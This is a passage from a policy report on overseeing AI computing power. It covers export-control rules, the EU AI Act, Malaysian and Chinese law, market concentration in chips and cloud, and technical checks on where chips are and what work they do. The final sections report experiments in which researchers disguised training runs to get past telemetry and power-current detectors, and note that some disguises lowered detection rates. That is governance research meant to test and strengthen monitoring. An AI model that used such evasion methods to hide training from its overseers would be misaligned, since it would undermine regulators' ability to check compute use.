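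BIS's position is weakest when it applies the rule's logic to the past. Since 2023, another provision has required a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now maintains that this always included chips in other countries if such a company used more than half of a data center's computing capacity, and Holland & Knight quotes its advice that violators should disclose their violations. Many companies had relied on BIS's own opinions that renting out computing power was not an export, and Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past deployments contestable. Whether the new reading would cover Glomfjord depends on Spring's share of the computing there, which can't be determined from the public figure that Spring accounts for nearly three quarters of Nscale's sales.

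The government seems to have disagreed about whether to issue the rule. In its announcement, BIS described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of division. The rule would still be hard to challenge in court, because Congress exempted export controls from most of the judicial review that applies to other agency rules. A challenger would probably have to argue that BIS exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution.

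These legal doubts may matter less in practice, because a foreign provider that wins in court still needs chips, and Nvidia can refuse to sell to it. Mint cites a CNBC report that Nvidia had already indicated it would not supply customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

### Pending bills and a voluntary accord

Congress may soon add a law about the chips themselves. In December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act. Both chambers still had to pass the package. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress time to block certain chip licences, and the Match Act would press allies to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment. The Remote Access Security Act is not one of the three, so passing them would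 not resolve the dispute over BIS's powers.

The third bill, the Chip Security Act, is the most relevant to inspection. It would require exported chips to have a security mechanism that can detect illegal diversion. The version a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement and lists possible mechanisms, including location checks and periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, makes the sound objection that an owner who can predict an audit can move the chips beforehand. The bill also does not guarantee that anyone will visit a data centre, since the department may choose a mechanism other than audits.

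In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman argues against the bills. In 1998 he voted to put communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after which foreign manufacturers built satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of American restrictions. He fears the same for AI chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from over 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite case is a fair warning, since export rules affect foreign buyers only while they need American goods. Huawei's growth is weaker evidence because American chips were already restricted in China, so it gives little indication of how buyers elsewhere would react to a security mechanism.

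The American developers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also made promises under the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026. CNA (2026) reported that after a meeting on 3 December they agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. By then they will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance.

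An external auditor could examine safety tests that a compute provider never sees. But the company hires the auditor, much as a shipowner picks its classification society. Nobody can enforce the accord if a company is late. Google and Nvidia are important to the supply of computing power, but the commitments that CNA lists concern how AI models behave, not who rents machines.

### European rules for model developers

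The EU's AI Act requires more of developers than American federal law does. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, including an estimate of the computation used in training, and give it to the European Commission on request. If that computation exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the act's threshold for systemic risk, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

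The Commission can request documents, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, order the company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These duties apply wherever the company is based and wherever it trained the model, because the EU is setting a condition for entering its market, much as a port state can set conditions for entering its harbours.

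Compute providers, however, have no comparable duties under the act. A cloud company that only rents out machines is not a provider of the model its customer trains, so it need not count the customer's FLOP or report a large training run. The Commission depends mainly on the developer's own estimate of training compute. Separate EU legislation requires larger data centres to report their energy use, but those reports cannot show which customer trained which model.

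A developer could also train a model in Europe and offer it only in Asia. The act would hardly apply, even though European inspectors could reach the machines.

### Malaysia as a host state

Malaysia has large data centres with many foreign customers, and it is under pressure from Washington. It requires permits for the export, transit and transshipment of high-performance AI chips of American origin. Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) dates these controls to 2025, while The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) dates them to July 2026. The 2025 date is very likely correct, because news agencies reported the requirement in July of that year. The permits cover chips leaving or passing through Malaysia, but not foreigners' use of chips installed there.

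Malaysia's government plans a law that would require companies to disclose who operates a data centre, where it is, how much electricity it uses and how many AI chips it imports. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has said the duty will cover only chips under US export controls. Malaysia would therefore collect information mostly where Washington wants it, and would know less about data centres that run Chinese chips. The Digital Ministry expects to present a data centre bill to parliament in 2027, well after the American licence deadline.

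For now, Johari's ministry does not have details from operators about their customers based in China. An analyst told The Straits Times that this was understandable, because operators never had to disclose such information and most have confidentiality agreements with their clients. He added that colocation operators may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power. A disclosure law could override the confidentiality agreements, but colocation operators could still report only what they know about those users.

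Reporters also asked the minister about a local firm that features in the US investigation of the cloud company Megaspeed. He said that if a company buys chips for its own data centres, he could not see what law the government would use to investigate. Malaysia can physically enter those data centres, but it apparently has no rule against renting computing power to a Chinese company.

Malaysia also has an economic reason to be cautious. Data centres made up 35% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. Like a country with an open ship register, it earns money by attracting companies that could go elsewhere, although US threats against tolerant governments now make leniency riskier.

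### China's own rules

China mostly regulates AI at the point where the public uses it. Companies that offer generative AI to people in mainland China must register their algorithms if the service can influence public opinion, and pass a security assessment before launch. They must also control what their models produce. The 2023 rules that introduced these duties exempt research and development of AI that a company does not offer to the public there. The published rules are therefore of limited use for finding out about a training run, though Chinese authorities have broad powers to demand information from companies.

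Other Chinese laws could put an international provider in a difficult position. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of the same year lets Chinese companies sue those who carry out foreign measures that China considers discriminatory. A provider with business in both countries could face American penalties if it keeps ByteDance as a customer and a Chinese lawsuit if it stops serving the company.

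Beijing also distrusts American checks on the hardware. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chips. Nvidia said its chips had no such back doors. The Chip Security Act would make these suspicions harder to dismiss.

### Constitutional and privacy limits on inspection

Even a government with clear authority over a building cannot always search it freely. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. Courts make an exception for a few closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing and mining. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to extend that exception to hotels and struck down a city rule that forced them to show their guest registers to police on demand, because owners could not have a neutral official review the demand before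 complying.

A compute provider's customer list is much like a hotel guest register. A law that let inspectors demand it on the spot would therefore be open to legal challenge, unless courts came to treat large data centres as a closely regulated industry. Congress could avoid the problem by giving providers time to object. That delay would be acceptable for checking past contracts, but it could be too long for stopping a training run.

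A requirement to file regular reports is easier to defend legally than surprise visits. The Supreme Court upheld record-keeping and reporting duties for banks in the 1970s, and held that customers have no constitutional privacy interest in ordinary bank records. Courts would probably treat a compute provider's billing data similarly. A customer's code and training data are more like papers in a rented office, and the government would very likely need a warrant for them.

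The Stored Communications Act of 1986 also restricts when companies that store or process data for the public may volunteer customer records to the government, so a provider that notices something alarming may have a legal reason not to report it. This probably explains why supporters of the Cloud Security Act say that American companies need "legal clarity" before they report suspicious customers.

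Bernabei and colleagues also ask whether a government can force a company to build or open a monitoring mechanism. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple help unlock the iPhone of a dead terrorism suspect. Apple resisted, and the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before a court could settle the dispute, so the question remains open. Bernabei and colleagues suggest that any mechanism on a chip should record only limited facts, such as whether a training run exceeded a threshold, and not the training data. That would protect trade secrets fairly well but would exclude much of what a safety inspector would want to know.

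### A customer cannot repair its ownership

The law gives inspectors much broader powers at the border. US customs officers can open an arriving container without a warrant, and a port inspector can hold a foreign ship until it meets treaty standards.

Different governments hold these powers over AI computing. Norway could enter the data centre at Glomfjord and disconnect the machines, but it has no agreed technical standard for judging a training run there. The EU has standards for developers but no inspectors in the data centres. The United States has a detailed rule, yet it would need Norway's permission to check compliance at Glomfjord.

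A customer can also do little to change its status under the November rule. A company with a Chinese parent remains covered however carefully it tests its models, whereas a shipowner can replace a faulty lifeboat and sail the next day. The company's provider can only apply for a licence, which BIS will consider case by case. BIS often attaches conditions to export licences, and here it could ask for usage records or site visits. That would make the system more like port inspection, but the United States alone would have set the standards, and the host state would still have to allow the visits.

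## Measurements of how concentrated AI computing is, and whether that is changing

The United States can set conditions for a data centre in Norway because the data centre's chips come from a supply chain that a few companies control. Analysts now measure concentration at most stages of that chain, but they count different things, and a company's share of sales can differ greatly from its share of the computing used to train the largest models.

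### Machines, factories and memory

The chip supply chain is most concentrated at its start. Chip factories print the finest circuits with lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines. It delivered about four dozen in 2025. Nikon and Canon compete with ASML in older lithography, which can still produce fairly advanced chips at a higher cost. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine but had not yet made a working chip with it.

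The research firm TrendForce estimates that TSMC took a record 72.5% of contract chipmakers' revenue in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung came second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4% (The Tribune, *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). These figures cover all contract-made chips, including those for cars and televisions, so they understate TSMC's importance for AI, since Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all depend on it for their main AI processors.

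The three largest Chinese contract chipmakers had a combined 8.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter, down from about 9.7% in 2022, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026). They have expanded a great deal, mostly in older types of chip, but demand has grown fastest for the most advanced ones.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data quickly. Three companies supply nearly all of it. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives SK hynix 50% of second-quarter revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (rounding brings the total to 101%). SK hynix had 58% a quarter earlier, so the three compete for customers. But an authority that wanted to control this memory would still need the cooperation of only two countries, South Korea and the United States.

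The Chinese company CXMT could become a fourth supplier of high-bandwidth memory. In the third quarter, it had 9% of the market for DRAM, the broader class of memory that includes high-bandwidth memory, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). That share gives little idea of how much high-bandwidth memory CXMT can make, which is what matters for Chinese AI chips.

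### Who designs and owns the installed chips

Sales in one quarter are a poor guide to who controls the chips already in data centres. The best public estimates of this are in *AI Chip Owners*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. It starts from chip sales and assigns the chips to owners using company disclosures, press reports and analysts' estimates. It converts the chips into H100 equivalents by comparing their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, so a million of Google's own AI chips, seventh-generation TPUs, count as 2.3 million H100s. The conversion is rough, because real performance depends on the task.

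Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which gives no exact share. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* estimates that Google holds about 25% of all AI compute sold since 2022, and that TPUs provide around three quarters of Google's compute. Google's TPUs therefore make up about 19% of the world total, so Nvidia's share is at most about 81%, and lower once other designers' chips are counted.

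Nvidia's vetting of its cloud partners does not cover any of these TPUs. This mattered less while Google kept them in its own data centres, but IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Google has begun supplying them to outside sites, with deals involving Oracle and Crux AI. Google will therefore also need to know who its buyers are.

Ownership of AI chips became more concentrated between early 2024 and late 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. The data leave out smuggled chips and some smaller owners, so the true share is probably a little lower. They also don't show where the chips are, and an American company may well own chips in Norway or Malaysia.

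Cloud revenue, by contrast, has become slightly less concentrated. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of the market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to figures from the market analysts Synergy Research Group reported in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Their combined share was 61%, down from the 63% that Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) reported a year earlier. AI services account for only about a third of this market, so a company that hosts many websites can have a large share and little to do with AI. Meta owns roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute but is absent from the ranking because it has no cloud business.

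Neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, are growing much faster than the market but are still small. CoreWeave, the largest, has a 2% share (Haranas, *Cloud Market Share Q3*, 2026). Nebius had revenue of $981 million in the quarter (Asianet Newsable, *CRWV vs IREN vs NBIS*), or about 0.6% of the market. Nine neoclouds were among the 40 largest cloud providers in the second quarter (ITPro, *Cloud infrastructure spending just hit an eight-year high*, 2026).

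Neoclouds' future share of AI computing is much less certain than their order books suggest. Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in 2026, according to IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026). But neoclouds must borrow heavily to build the data centres that would earn this money, and the analyst firm GlobalData expects the weaker ones to merge or be bought. A regulator's list of neoclouds may therefore become much shorter within a few years.

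Neoclouds are also less independent of the large companies than the rankings imply. Nebius has a $12 billion contract with Meta, and IREN has a $9.7 billion contract with Microsoft. Microsoft rents some of the capacity it gets from neoclouds to its own customers. The neocloud running the machines may then know only that Microsoft is using them, not which of Microsoft's customers is, just as a colocation landlord may not know who is using its tenant's machines.

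### How much the largest developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates chip use rather than ownership. It covers the compute that five leading developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025, based on disclosures of electrical power, financial filings and studies of individual data centres. In the table, SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX bought in 2026.

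| Developer | Median estimate (million H100 equivalents) | 90% interval | Where the machines mostly come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Its parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Its own data centres |

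The medians for the five developers add up to the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by then, but delivered chips take months to install, so Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million were in operation. The five developers therefore used between 38% and 51% of working AI compute. The remaining 49% to 62%, which oversight of these five companies alone would miss, probably went to smaller developers, open-weight models, recommender systems and fields such as biology and robotics.

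These companies also use most of their computing for work other than training flagship models. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research in 2025, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

A very large training run needs only a small fraction of the world's chips. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 38,000 H100s, or 0.24% of 16 million. The five largest owners hold 71% of compute, and the remaining 29% amounts to about 5.8 million H100 equivalents, roughly 150 times what the run requires. Those chips are scattered among many owners, few of whom have 38,000 in one cluster. A regulator could learn how many of these owners are able to train such a model from a register of large clusters, but not from the share held by the top five.

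Epoch AI also considers what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's compute and kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world total tripled. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, but it shows that the computing behind leading models could become more concentrated even while the number of rental firms grows.

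### When the developer owns the data centre

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI account for 3.2 of the 6.1 million H100 equivalents in the table, or 52%. Most of this computing runs on machines that belong to the developer or its parent company, so about half of the computing that the largest developers use has no independent provider that could inspect it. That share is approximate, partly because Meta had started to rent some machines by late 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that cloud billing records do not cover machines on a developer's own premises.

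Renting creates a lasting relationship that a regulator could use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI reportedly rents computing mostly under long-term contracts, so its providers deal with it for years.

Some developers have also become providers. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year. SpaceX's share of the cloud market is now about 3%, up from nothing a year earlier. As an outside party, xAI could check what Anthropic does at Colossus 1, but it is a competitor and would have a commercial interest in learning how Anthropic trains its models, and possibly in finding fault with them.

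Google is in a similar position on a larger scale. It says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Google also rents machines from SpaceX.

Cloud companies often own part of the developers they host. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google owned about 14% of Anthropic, according to court documents from 2025. Later funding rounds will have changed these numbers, but the conflict of interest remains. The cloud company would be checking a customer it partly owns, whereas marine insurance clubs are owned by the shipowners they check. If a cloud company suspended a large training run, it would lose rental income and reduce the value of its stake in the developer.

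The boundary between the two is also unclear in daily operation. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines for its own customers, and Epoch AI thinks that counting this computing power would raise OpenAI's total by around 25%. OpenAI does not control those machines, so an inspector who asked it for a list of everything running its models would get an incomplete answer.

### Ports, registers and insurers

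Shipping has no equivalent of ASML or TSMC. There are several thousand ports, and the three largest ship registers (Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands) together account for a little under half of the world's tonnage. Only marine insurance is highly concentrated, with the twelve insurers of the International Group covering about 87% of tonnage. Five companies own 71% of AI compute, so its ownership is more concentrated than the ship registers but less concentrated than marine insurance.

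Port inspection works fairly well without concentration, because governments cooperate and share their records. The oil price cap relied on insurers with a larger share of their market than TSMC has of contract chipmaking, but it still ran into trouble when hundreds of tankers stopped using them.

How long it takes to replace a company therefore matters more than its market share. Russian insurers could write new policies almost at once. Building a data centre takes longer, though xAI said it built the first part of Colossus in 122 days. Building an advanced chip factory takes years, and ASML and its suppliers needed around two decades to turn extreme ultraviolet lithography into a commercial product. Chipmakers and their equipment suppliers are therefore much harder to replace than marine insurers were, but compute providers, which would do most of the checking, are the easiest part of the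 AI supply chain to replace.

### Chinese chips and the models trained on them

Huawei reportedly shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, which looks small next to the world total. Epoch AI estimates that the global stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100 equivalents, so it grew by an average of nearly 7 million per half-year. Even on the generous assumption that every Huawei processor matched an H100, Huawei's shipments would equal less than 9% of that half-year growth, and the rest of the industry has grown since. Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, add to the Chinese total.

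Huawei cannot easily catch up by ordering more processors from SMIC, which makes them without extreme ultraviolet machines. This raises costs and reduces the number of usable chips. US rules have also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024.

But even a limited supply is enough to train large models. In April 2025, Huawei researchers described Pangu Ultra, a language model with 135 billion parameters that they had trained on 8,192 of the company's Ascend processors. It learned from 13.2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token:

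6 × 1.35 × 10¹¹ × 1.32 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Pangu Ultra's training compute is just above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The leading American developers had already passed 10²⁶ operations, so their largest training runs used at least ten times as much compute.

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, had failed to complete a training run on Huawei chips and had gone back to Nvidia's for training, while using Huawei's for inference. Pangu Ultra is also weaker evidence of Chinese self-sufficiency than it seems, because the analysis firm TechInsights has found parts made by Taiwan's TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend processors.

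Ansari warns that the period when concentrated manufacturing makes hardware controls practical is ending. That may prove right, but the 2026 sales figures do not show it yet. TSMC's share is at a record high, and the Chinese factories' combined share is below its 2022 level. If Chinese production grows rapidly, the United States will lose influence over developers who use it, but those developers will still depend on very few companies, with Huawei and SMIC as chokepoints under Beijing's authority.

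### Training across several sites

Large developers already spread single training runs over more than one data centre. Google said in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra this way, and OpenAI said the same of GPT-4.5 in 2025. The authorities at one site may therefore see only part of a run, which would complicate oversight if the sites were in different countries. Spreading a run across sites does not reduce the number of companies involved.

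Training over the open internet, with each participant contributing some machines, would be harder to oversee through compute providers. So far, such training runs have been much smaller. In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect completed INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. The training used up to 112 H100s on three continents and, by the same rule of thumb, took about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

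Covenant-72B, presented in March 2026, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Around 20 participants contributed at a time, each with eight B200s. The training took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 but only about a twentieth of the EU's threshold and about a two-hundredth of 10²⁶.

An eightfold increase in 16 months is nearly fivefold a year. The computation used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so these two runs are no evidence that the gap is closing. Jaime Sevilla, measuring from the far smaller experiments of 2020, estimated that internet-based training grew about 20-fold a year. The gap would narrow quickly at that rate, but growth from such a small base is a poor guide to growth once a project needs thousands of expensive chips.

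Such projects still need advanced chips. About 160 B200s have a combined TPP of 5.8 million, less than half the limit in the November rule. Even if a single data centre had supplied all of them to a Chinese company, the rule's remote-access provision would not have required a licence.

### The falling cost of a given ability

Better training methods are a greater threat to oversight based on compute. They let developers reach the same performance with less computation each year, and estimates of the annual reduction range from about 3-fold to 60-fold.

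The low estimates come from measuring how well models predict text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months (with a margin of error from 5 to 14 months), a factor of 2.8 a year. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested a factor of about four a year.

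Aaron Scher reached the figure of 60 in December 2025 by estimating how much training compute later models needed to match earlier ones on a set of broad tests. This method captures improvements that the text-prediction measure misses, such as better data and further training after the main run. But it also includes gains from copying, since a newcomer can train on the answers of a stronger model that somebody else has already built. Some models may also have been trained on material close to the tests. The high figure is therefore a better estimate of how fast others can catch up than of how fast the leaders are improving their methods.

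Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the measured gain in efficiency appears only at large scale. If so, a small developer's gain is smaller than the measured average.

Suppose that the compute needed for some ability falls sixfold a year, and that developing it takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. After *t* years it takes 10²⁶ ÷ 6^*t*. This drops below 10²⁵ when 6^*t* exceeds 10:

*t* = ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years

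That is about 15 months, or around March 2028 for someone counting from December 2026. The answer depends heavily on the assumed rate.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months |
| 6 times | 15 months |
| 10 times | 12 months |
| 60 times | 7 months |

At that point a model with the same ability no longer crosses the EU's threshold. A Chinese company that stays just below the November rule's limit at one foreign data centre could also train it, though this would take about 13 months. Chips also become around 30% more cost-effective each year, so the price of training such a model falls faster than the amount of computation it needs.

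The leading developers benefit from the same methods and are also increasing their compute, so regulators can continue to monitor the most capable models by concentrating on a few very large clusters. Monitoring models with a particular dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, is harder because every year more companies can afford to train one.

The fall in compute requirements affects plans to build controls into chips. Ansari cites an estimate that such controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. Over the shortest total, five and a half years, the compute needed for a fixed ability would fall to about 1/400 of its current level if it fell threefold each year, and to about 1/19,000 if it fell sixfold. Neither rate is reliable over that long a period, but even the slower one would put the abilities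 of today's largest training runs within reach of many compute owners.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) goes further and calls the view of American chips as a permanent chokepoint outdated. Its main example is DeepSeek, which built competitive models for much less money than its American rivals. This is good evidence that efficiency can make up for some missing hardware. But DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia chips, so the case hardly shows that a developer can do without American designs. Chatham House also recommends compute thresholds as one of several layers of control, although the efficiency gains it cites against export controls weaken thresholds too, because developers can build capable models with less compute.

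### From training to inference

Computation is also shifting from training models to running them (inference). Research and training took a smaller share of OpenAI's compute in 2025 than in 2024. Goemans and colleagues give two examples of extra inference making up for less training. A 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 matched larger reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, after researchers had it generate many answers and combine them. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text.

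This exchange has limits, and success on a few tests does not make a small model equal to a large one in general. But the exchange changes which machines an authority would have to watch. Unlike a large training run, inference divides easily into separate requests, and a small model fits on a single chip. Someone who needs a million attempts at a problem can spread them across a dozen companies' data centres, and none of those companies would see an unusually large customer.

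## Technical tests of location, workload and usage checks

If an authority cannot judge a customer by the size of its orders, it needs evidence from the machines themselves about where a chip is, how much work it does and of what kind. Most published tests of these methods date from 2026. In the table, "deployed" means in routine use, "tested" means tried on real machines or in a simulation, and "designed" means proposed but not yet tried.

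| Method | What an inspector would learn | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Visit to the data centre | Which chips are there | Deployed |
| Signal delay | How far a chip can be from a known server | Tested in small trials |
| Recall of randomly chosen chips | Whether the owner still has them nearby | Designed |
| Usage counters on the chip | Whether the chip is training a model | Tested on nine types of chip |
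| Current probe on the power cable | Whether the chip is training, or doing undeclared work | Tested on one chip |
| Power meter for a whole site | Whether a large training run is under way | Tested in simulation |
| Audit of a provider's logs | How much compute each customer could have used | Designed, using existing billing records |
| Recording of network traffic | Whether traffic matches the declared work | Designed |
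| Meter built into the chip | How many FLOP the chip has performed | Designed |

### Locating a chip by signal delay

No signal travels faster than light. If a server in a known place sends a chip a message and receives the reply after a time *t*, the chip can be no farther away than:

distance = speed of light × *t* ÷ 2

The calculation divides by two because the signal travels both ways. At 300,000 km per second, a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. An inspector who does not control the route should use the larger figure, because the signal may travel by radio at nearly full speed.

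Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip should be in neighbouring Malaysia. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Hainan island, nearly 2,000 km away, and the Chinese mainland beyond it. A reply after 20 milliseconds means the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 km, including much of southern China. But a busy network also causes delays, so a slow reply does not show that the chip is far away.

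The server also has to verify that the reply came from the right chip. Advanced AI chips contain unique secret keys that they can use to sign replies. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how such a chip could respond to challenges from several landmark servers. Each response gives a maximum distance between the chip and that server, so the chip must be where the resulting circles overlap. Satellite signals could provide a second check, but the chips' owners or users would probably have to install antennas.

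*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes the closest thing to a field trial. It checked a cloud machine's response times against its true location and 11 false ones around the world. The method accepted the true location and rejected nine of the false ones, but could not rule out the other two. It also discarded one of the 169 probes that responded, which had recorded an impossibly short delay because its own location was registered incorrectly. The test used honest timings, and catching an operator who interferes with the timings is harder.

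*GeoFINDR* (2025) starts from the location that a cloud provider declares and measures delays to landmarks near that location. It measures the delay inside the provider's own network separately, because an unexpectedly long delay there can indicate that the declared location is false.

These trials located cloud machines rather than individual chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that a rudimentary prototype of a chip-level check already exists for Nvidia's H100. It estimates that the chip software would cost under $1 million and that a network of landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia is developing its own version, which will reportedly work first on its Blackwell chips. But Nvidia's software is optional for customers, and smugglers have no reason to use it. The Chip Security Act could make such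 a check compulsory.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as high. That seems generous, since they also explain that operators could manipulate the delays or take over a landmark server. They recommend keeping a register of where each chip should be and placing many landmarks near high-risk countries. Even then, the method could not locate a chip between the factory and its installation, when it has no network connection.

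A location check also does not detect or prevent remote access. The chips at Glomfjord are where they should be, so they would pass every test of this kind even while ByteDance used them from China.

An authority could instead ask owners to bring randomly chosen chips, identified by serial number, to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. The sample can be fairly small. If a tenth of a large shipment has gone missing, the chance that 30 randomly chosen chips include at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, because data centres already replace faulty chips. At one centre with 1,056 chips, about 0.45% needed replacing each year. But embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake chip, and nobody has tried the scheme.

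### Telling training from other work

Inference and training put different loads on a chip. For inference, the chip runs data forwards through the model once for each piece of output. For training, it also works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward run. It then updates the parameters. These steps affect power draw, memory use and temperature in ways that software can be trained to recognise.

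Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to distinguish training from other work using nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, taken once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine types of chip, and trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. It was 98.2% accurate, detecting 98.9% of training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of other work. A classifier trained on one type of data-centre chip was usually more than 90% accurate on another, but results were much worse between gaming and data-centre chips.

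A false-alarm rate of 3% can make most alarms false when few customers break the rules. Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers, ten of whom are secretly training models. If the rates from the experiment applied, the software would flag all or nearly all of the ten, but also about 30 of the 990 others, so about three in four alarms would be false. The provider could raise the threshold for an alarm, but the software would then miss more secret training.

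Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and improving the software to detect them. They tested the software on each of 20 kinds of disguise after training it only on the others. Detection fell below 90% for five of the 20, and accuracy on the hardest work was between 43% and 87%.

Their method also assumes that nobody has tampered with the readings. This is reasonable when a cloud provider monitors its tenants, since the provider controls the underlying system, but much less so when a government monitors the provider, because the provider could report false numbers.

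An inspector can avoid relying on those numbers by measuring the current from outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took 930 five-second recordings while it ran 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The parameter update stood out most because the chip spends most of that step waiting for memory and draws less power.

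The researchers also made 680 recordings of disguised training. Software trained on other disguises detected three of the four kinds at least 99% of the time, but detected the hardest kind only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. A rule for spotting the parameter update raised the detection rate for that kind to at least 98%. All four disguises slowed training, by 28% to 69%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach and trained software only on the declared work, here inference and idling, so that it would flag anything else. On one H200 GPU, it detected all 188 periods of training hidden within declared inference, typically after three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

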